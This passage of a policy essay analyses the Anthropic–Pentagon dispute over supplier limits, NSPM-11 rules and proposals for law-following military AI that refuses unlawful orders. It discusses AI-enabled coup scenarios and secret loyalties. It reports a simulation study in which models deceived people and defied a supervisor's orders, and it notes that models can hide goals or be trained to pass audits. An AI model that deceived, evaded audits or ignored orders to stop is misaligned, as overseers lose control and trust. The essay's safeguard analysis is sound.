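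Katsas is persuasive that the refusal triggered the Pentagon's response, but the refusal alone doesn't explain why the response was so broad. A dispute over one contract term gave Hegseth no obvious reason to forbid a caterer on a military base to buy Claude for its bookkeeping. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as having increased the risk. Anthropic may have lost its contract because it refused, and its public criticism may have made the punishment worse. That would partly reconcile the two courts' conclusions, since Lin was also judging the bans by Trump and Hegseth, but she found the formal designation retaliatory as well.

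Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary rather than Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept if the majority's reading covers every company that designs limits into its software. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.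 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

The Washington designation stays in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it. It is enough on its own to bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, even though Anthropic won more in the California case. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that there had been no further action in that case.

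### The June rules for suppliers

NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, turned the Pentagon's complaints into general rules. One requires that no commercial entity be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system without government approval. Another lets the government end a supplier's contracts for a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policy.

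There are good reasons for the rule on disabling systems. A company that can switch off a military's AI has power over every operation that depends on it, and so does anyone who hacks or bribes the company. The rule would have changed little for the government version of Claude, if Lin is right that Anthropic couldn't interfere with a deployed model. It matters more for software that a supplier runs on its own computers or updates every week.

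The same rule could delay an urgent repair. Suppose a supplier learns that its model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers and wants to turn off target recognition at once. It has to ask government officials, who may be in the middle of an offensive. They might be right to refuse, since turning off the system could leave their own troops exposed. But in a secret programme, those officials and a few of the supplier's cleared staff may be the only people who know about the request. If every such request went to the defence committees within a day, someone outside the Pentagon could question the decision, and the supplier still couldn't act alone. A contractor that wants to raise the matter with Congress also has to consider the November order limiting such contacts.

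The rule on contracts is harder to apply fairly. The word "pattern" suggests that one refusal shouldn't be enough, but officials could count several refusals of the same term as a pattern, or count a chief executive's newspaper interviews towards one. Judges Katsas and Lin both treated Anthropic's advocacy as protected speech, so a termination that cited an essay would be open to challenge. The government would be much safer citing the refusal of a contract term.

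### Who should be able to say no

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that the people in charge of a secret programme can weaken most internal checks but can't rewrite a contract without the other party. If the contract forbids a use, somebody outside the chain of command has to agree before that use is allowed. An official with doubts can also point to the clause, as they could to a public list of banned uses. In Forethought's scenario of an openly loyal army, a developer's refusal could stop the leader before any soldier has to refuse.

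Anthropic's experience exposes a weakness in this argument, because the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. A supplier's limit is a useful check on officials who keep their contracts, but a poor one on officials who would secretly break a contract, unless an insider tells the supplier. Giving the supplier's cleared staff access to usage records would help, but the Pentagon would then have to trust a private company with details of its secret operations.

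The objection to a private veto is also strong. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. He may not know why an operation is necessary, and he may have investors or foreign customers to please. A battery commander with 90 seconds to stop a missile has no time to ask the company for permission. A less scrupulous executive with the power to decide which wars an army's software will support could also favour one side in a constitutional crisis, even without the secret loyalty that Forethought fears. Michael appealed to this worry when he welcomed the September ruling, writing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

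But this objection applies mainly to a company that can interfere during an operation. Declining in advance to supply a product for a stated use is much less intrusive, because the military knows the limit before it makes plans and can buy something else. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. On the evidence Lin had, Anthropic's limits were mostly of the less intrusive kind. The exception is the arrangement Michael described, in which officers would have had to call the company for permission. If Anthropic did propose it, that was a mistake, because it would have given the company a say in individual operations.

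The Pentagon can reply that advance notice isn't always enough, because contractors build Claude into their own products. A general may rely on planning software from one company without knowing that a second company's terms restrict it. This is a real supply-chain problem that may justify requiring contractors to disclose such terms or replace the component, but it doesn't require a government-wide ban on Anthropic.

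### What several suppliers change

The Pentagon's bargaining position depends on what it would lose by switching. Suppose Claude is worth $500 million a year to the Pentagon, the next best model is worth $450 million a year, and switching costs $100 million. Losing Claude would then cost the Pentagon $200 million over two years. If no other model could replace it, the loss would be $1 billion. In this example, a good competitor removes four-fifths of Anthropic's bargaining power.

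Anthropic had more of that power in 2024 than in 2026. It says it was the first company to put advanced models on the government's classified networks. By May 2026 the Pentagon had eight other companies to choose from.

The arithmetic also works against suppliers as a group. When several officials must sign for a weapon, one refusal stops it. When several companies can supply the software, one acceptance is enough. If each company would independently insist on a limit with the probability shown, the chance that all of them hold out is:

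| Capable suppliers | Each insists with probability 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 9 | 1% | 39% |

Even if nine companies were all fairly principled, at least one would probably accept the Pentagon's terms. They could try to refuse together, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on terms of sale. Their employees have more freedom to speak. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

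Each company can also see what happened to the first one that refused, so their decisions aren't independent. Losing the agreement itself would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, but the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, the penalty was at least ten times the value of the contract. Harris and Cho note that many people started using Claude after the dispute, which probably reduced the loss, but a smaller supplier with few customers outside defence couldn't count on that.

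Having several suppliers still benefits the Pentagon and, in some ways, everyone else, because no single executive can dictate terms to the armed forces and a secret loyalty could do less damage. It also weakens the case for the designation. Hegseth told Amodei he had many other vendors, so he could have moved the work to them and let Anthropic's agreement lapse, as Amodei had offered. The six-month phase-out suggests that switching was slower than Hegseth implied. That supports his worry about depending on one company but makes it harder to believe he considered Claude too dangerous to use.

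### Limits written by Congress

A third position is that setting these limits is the job of a legislature, not of the Pentagon or a company. Elected members would be responsible for the limits, and every supplier would work under the same rules. The Pentagon couldn't escape a limit by finding a more compliant company, and an honest company wouldn't lose business to a less scrupulous one.

If Congress banned AI surveillance of Americans without a warrant, the Pentagon's own contract term, "all lawful uses", would exclude that surveillance in every contract from the day the law took effect. Anthropic could then sign without giving up that limit. Much of the disagreement in 2026 arose because the law barely addressed either use.

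A law could do less about Anthropic's other objection, because Congress can't make a model reliable by legislating. Finding out whether a particular version of Claude can tell a tank from a bus takes testing, and the model changes faster than Congress can update a law. Congress could instead require independent tests of each model before the Pentagon uses it to select targets, and require the supplier to disclose what it knows about the model's failures. This would inform the people who decide without giving the company a veto. The depleted testing office would need more staff to do this well.

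Secrecy would make a law harder to enforce, as it does a contract, because few legislators may know about the programme in question. But a law would still bind officials and soldiers directly, while a contract binds only the Pentagon as a customer. An engineer who saw a banned use could report a crime or a breach of statute to the inspector general, not just a breach of contract.

The largest difficulty is getting a law passed. Senators have introduced bills on autonomous weapons, but none had become law by early December 2026. If suppliers may not set limits, the Pentagon decides alone until a law is in place, and a president who likes that arrangement can prolong it with a veto.

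A temporary limit would give neither side the final say. A supplier could state in its contract that its model may not select human targets without an operator's approval, publish the clause, and let it expire when Congress passes a law on the subject. The supplier would be unable to turn off the model and would have no role in individual operations. The Pentagon could accept the clause or buy from another company. This would work only if the supplier risked nothing worse than losing the sale, so Congress would also need to amend the law that the D.C. Circuit applied. Adding the word "maliciously" before "manipulate" would probably exclude a company that openly sells a product with limits, while still covering one that hides them.

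## Proposals for military AI that refuses unlawful orders

A supplier's contract can forbid certain uses of its software, but the supplier may never learn of a breach. Engineers could instead build the limit into the software, so that the weapon refuses an unlawful order. Soldiers already have a legal duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and a similar rule in machines could restore some of the protection lost when they replace soldiers.

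### What law-following AI would do

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents with government power should serve the people who instruct them, but only within the law. They define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. An "AI henchman" is their term for an agent that breaks the law whenever this helps its boss. A henchman might obey many laws for tactical reasons, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it would break them once its boss was sure of getting away with it.

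Their military example is set in 2032. A president who is losing an election sends a secret order through an AI adviser to a team of AI agents that carries out cyber operations. The agents find out that her opponent will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus, so they hack the bus and steer it over the edge. Soldiers would have had a duty to refuse this order. The law also deters officials by threatening to punish them personally, but that threat has no effect on software.

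The agent would read statutes and court rulings, work out which ones applied, and consult human lawyers in hard cases, so engineers wouldn't have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this will become practical because language models can already reason about legal texts. In tests from 2023 that they cite, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time. They were counting on further progress and did not claim that those models were good enough.

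These proposals don't require an agent to obey every law. They give priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic rules about injuring others, and might let an agent take some legal risks. If ordered to attack, the agent would presumably check who gave the order, whether that person had authority over the operation, and whether the laws of war allowed the target.

Under the proposal for law-following AI, the law would give AI agents duties without making them legal persons with rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation. Since punishing a drone achieves little, the requirement to design agents that obey the law matters more for armed forces than the agents' legal status.

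*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that officials verify that an AI agent will obey the law, even when told not to, before they give it government power. They might require a minimum score on tests of this. The longer article also suggests that Congress could require government AI agents to run only on chips that reject uncertified software. A president might find that harder to get around than a software rule, because he would need other chips to run an uncertified agent.

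The basic requirement is that the AI agent refuse unlawful orders. Forethought also proposes that it alert independent people if anyone asks it to help with a coup. A weapon should refuse openly, because otherwise a commander whose drone stays on the ground can't tell whether it has refused or has a flat battery.

All this is still a research proposal. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) don't claim that the scholars reached a consensus.

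### Whose reading of the law

A president and a court are most likely to disagree about the law in the kind of crisis the proposal is meant for. An agent that relied on its own judgement might reach a conclusion that few lawyers shared, and thousands of copies might then act on it.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, because these can prevent punishment without making the act legal. But many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, so the agent would sometimes have little to base its prediction on.

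O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents that sometimes reject the president's legal interpretations. Those interpretations bind the executive branch and usually come from the Office of Legal Counsel. A drone bound by that office's opinions would have accepted the orders for the boat strikes, but one that predicted court rulings might have refused them.

Giving courts the last word creates a different danger, because if every agent followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change how they all behaved and would come under enormous pressure. Forethought has a similar worry about a committee that interprets the rules for military AI. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, human soldiers would probably ignore it, but machines trained to defer to it would obey. Forethought suggests training AI to predict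 what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, though it admits this is less well defined. Its firmest advice is to test systems beforehand on a huge number of unlikely and controversial cases.

### Remedies for armed forces

A rule to obey the law wouldn't be enough, because some steps towards a coup may be legal. Forethought thinks inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system might be legal, for example. Its report therefore recommends several other protections, most of which a government would have to impose on itself.

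| Remedy | Who would enforce it | Could the person it restrains switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that won't help anyone seize power | The developer, in training; the government, through its contracts | A president could, if his officials can retrain the model |
| No loyalty to a single official | Officials who write the specification, and independent testers | A leader could, if he controls the specification |
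| Several independent suppliers | Purchasing officials, or the legislature by law | Only slowly, because existing weapons stay in service |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Outside auditors | An executive could refuse them access, unless the buyer insists |
| Shared control of weapons | Technical locks, and a law that names the people who hold the codes | A leader could, if he alone controls software updates |

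Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. They could fight abroad, or against invaders and hostile AI systems at home, but only human troops could deal with a human uprising. This rule would require much less legal reasoning than a general duty to obey the law, but a leader could still claim that protesters were foreign invaders.

If a military's suppliers use AI from different developers, those systems could monitor one another. Forethought wants auditors who look for hidden goals to have access to the model's internal workings, training data and training code. The developer would also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which inspectors could check later to see whether anybody had altered it.

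Forethought describes two ways to share control. Each officer could command a small group of weapons, so that a general would have to work through human subordinates. Alternatively, any order to a large group could require approval from several people, with more approvals for bigger decisions and perhaps a court veto.

Suppose there are 1,000 drones and a plotter needs 200. If 20 captains each command 50 drones, he needs four willing captains. If each captain has an independent 10% chance of agreeing, he has about a 13% chance of finding at least four. If four named officials must all approve the order instead, and each has the same independent chance of agreeing, his chance is one in 10,000. But dividing the drones among captains has a different advantage, because the other captains may have up to 800 drones to resist him with.

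Forethought also wants an off-switch that a human can operate remotely and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. This would help if weapons took part in a coup, but a plotter who held the switch could shut down every drone except those he controlled. The switch therefore needs as much protection as the launch codes, and different people should hold it for different parts of the force.

A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought still thinks they would prevent many coups, because some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A government also can't change a supplier's terms on its own, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests it can make insisting on them very expensive for the supplier.

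### An order against a legislature

Suppose a parliament is about to vote on removing a president. He orders 200 armed drones to surround the building and fire on anyone who tries to enter.

In a system with one authoriser, the president enters his code, the software confirms that it is his, and the drones take off. Technicians at the launch site may see them leave, but nobody else has to agree.

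Now suppose a second code is required, held by an officer whom only parliament can remove. She refuses to enter it. The president tells her that gunmen have seized the parliamentary chamber, but she phones someone inside and learns that this is false. If he can suspend her and appoint an acting replacement, he can keep trying candidates until one agrees to enter the code. If each candidate independently has an 80% chance of refusing, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five agrees. The law could keep the drones locked while her post was vacant, but an enemy could then ground them by killing one officer. Parliament could reduce this risk by choosing a deputy in advance.

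In the third version, only the president's code is needed, but the model controlling the drones can refuse and report. It recognises the building, finds no lawful basis for the attack and keeps the drones on the ground. It also alerts the speaker of parliament and the constitutional court, so the president's opponents learn of the plan before he can try again.

A more careful president could tell some drones to close a few streets and others to attack armed men near a particular door, describing the parliamentary guards as terrorists and never mentioning parliament. Forethought notes that some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions, so it wants people to review logs of how officials use AI. A review the following week would come too late for this vote. The president could also block the model's message, or order engineers to install a version that doesn't refuse. The threat of losing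 a career wouldn't deter a model as it might an officer, but replacing the model has much the same effect as dismissing the officer, and the model can't tell a newspaper why it objected.

| | One authoriser | Two independent authorisers | A model that can refuse and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can approve? | The president | The president and the officer together | The president, unless the model refuses |
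| Who can refuse? | Nobody | The officer | The model |
| Who finds out? | Staff at the launch site | The officer and anyone she tells | The speaker and the court, if the message gets through |
| What happens after a refusal? | Nobody is able to refuse | The president can't lawfully remove her | Engineers can replace the model |

The second officer is the stronger check, because she can telephone parliament and the president can't reprogram her. But she might be frightened or bribed, or approve an order whose purpose she doesn't understand. The two checks would work better together if the model also sent its refusal to the officer, so that she could look into the reasons before deciding. Installing new software would also have to require both codes, or the president could get around her by changing the software.

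### How well refusals and audits work

Models sometimes comply with requests they should refuse and refuse requests they should accept. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, which correctly refused between 85% and 99% of forbidden requests, depending on the test, and complied with only 71% to 85% of acceptable ones. These were requests to a chatbot, not orders to a weapon, and newer models may do better.

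Even a 99% refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each new wording of an order had an independent 1% chance of success, a leader who tried 100 wordings would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Logs would reveal these attempts on an official system but might not on a private copy.

A model can disobey lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that put 12 language models through simulated crises. The models sometimes took catastrophic actions or deceived people without being told to, and even launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning ability did not remove the problem. Because these were simulations with general-purpose models, they don't show how a carefully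 tested weapon would behave. Even so, the results show why testers need to check whether a model obeys an order to stop, as well as whether it refuses an unlawful order to attack.

Hidden goals are harder to test for, because a model with one may behave well whenever it seems to be under examination. Researchers have begun developing audits for such goals, but Forethought said in 2025 that much more work was needed. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with inspecting missiles. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Russian missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, and they did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no comparable test. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

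An imperfect audit would still be useful. Suppose one model in a hundred has a secret loyalty, and an audit detects 70% of those models without raising false alarms. A model that passes has about a 0.3% chance of having a secret loyalty, down from 1%. An executive who faced a 70% chance of discovery might also decide not to build one in. But if a company knew exactly how the auditors worked, it could train a model to pass, and the detection rate might be much lower.

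### Objections and replies

Commanders need predictable weapons. If a drone refuses to attack a tank because it misreads the law, soldiers who were relying on it may die. O'Keefe and colleagues can reply that their proposal concentrates on the most important laws and may allow an agent some legal risk, so the agent needn't stop at every doubt. A military could also have the model check the mission before take-off, when a commander would still have time to question a refusal or choose another weapon. But this check wouldn't catch an attack that became unlawful after take-off, for example because a school bus had driven up beside the tank.

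The law is often uncertain in combat, where reasonable officers can disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A model could leave such judgements to a human and refuse only plainly unlawful orders, much as soldiers must. *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, suggests that if the law was truly ambiguous in a constitutional crisis, military AI could stay out and leave the crisis to human troops. Davidson has warned that staying out, though it seems cautious, could help a plotter who already controlled a few loyal drones.

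Enemies could also exploit a weapon's legal limits, for instance by painting a red cross on an ammunition store. The laws of war already forbid this trick, and it works on human pilots too, but an enemy who finds a disguise that fools one drone can use it against every drone with the same software. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that governments may have to adopt AI agents to keep up with foreign competitors, and present law-following AI as a way to do so without giving up the rule of law. Enemies would have fewer chances to exploit Forethought's rule against firing on citizens, because it wouldn't restrict weapons fighting abroad. An invader could still disguise his troops as local civilians, and human soldiers would then have to deal with them.

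The objection about democracy is harder to answer. A machine that can refuse a president's order has power that no voter gave it, and its developer may have decided how it uses that power. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that this is why it should follow the law rather than its developer's values. Elected legislators make the law, and courts have established ways of settling what it means. The power is also limited, because a machine can't govern a country just by refusing orders. But a refusal can still decide who wins a conflict. For example, a government could lose to an armed rebellion if its drones wrongly judged the order to stop it illegal.

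Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state control the refusal rules, the records and the final approval of any attack. The supplier's model would only give advice, and the military could replace it without changing those rules. This would meet the US government's demand that no company be able to interfere with military AI, and it would also stop a supplier from quietly changing what a weapon refuses to do. Wei and Shu are promoting their own design and report no experiments.

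This design protects much less against a president who is himself the danger. If "the state" means officials he can dismiss, he can have them change the rules when he needs the drones. The legislature could instead set the rules by law and require that a military official and an officer appointed by the legislature both approve any change to the software that applies them. The supplier would then have no veto, and the president alone couldn't stop the AI from refusing unlawful orders.
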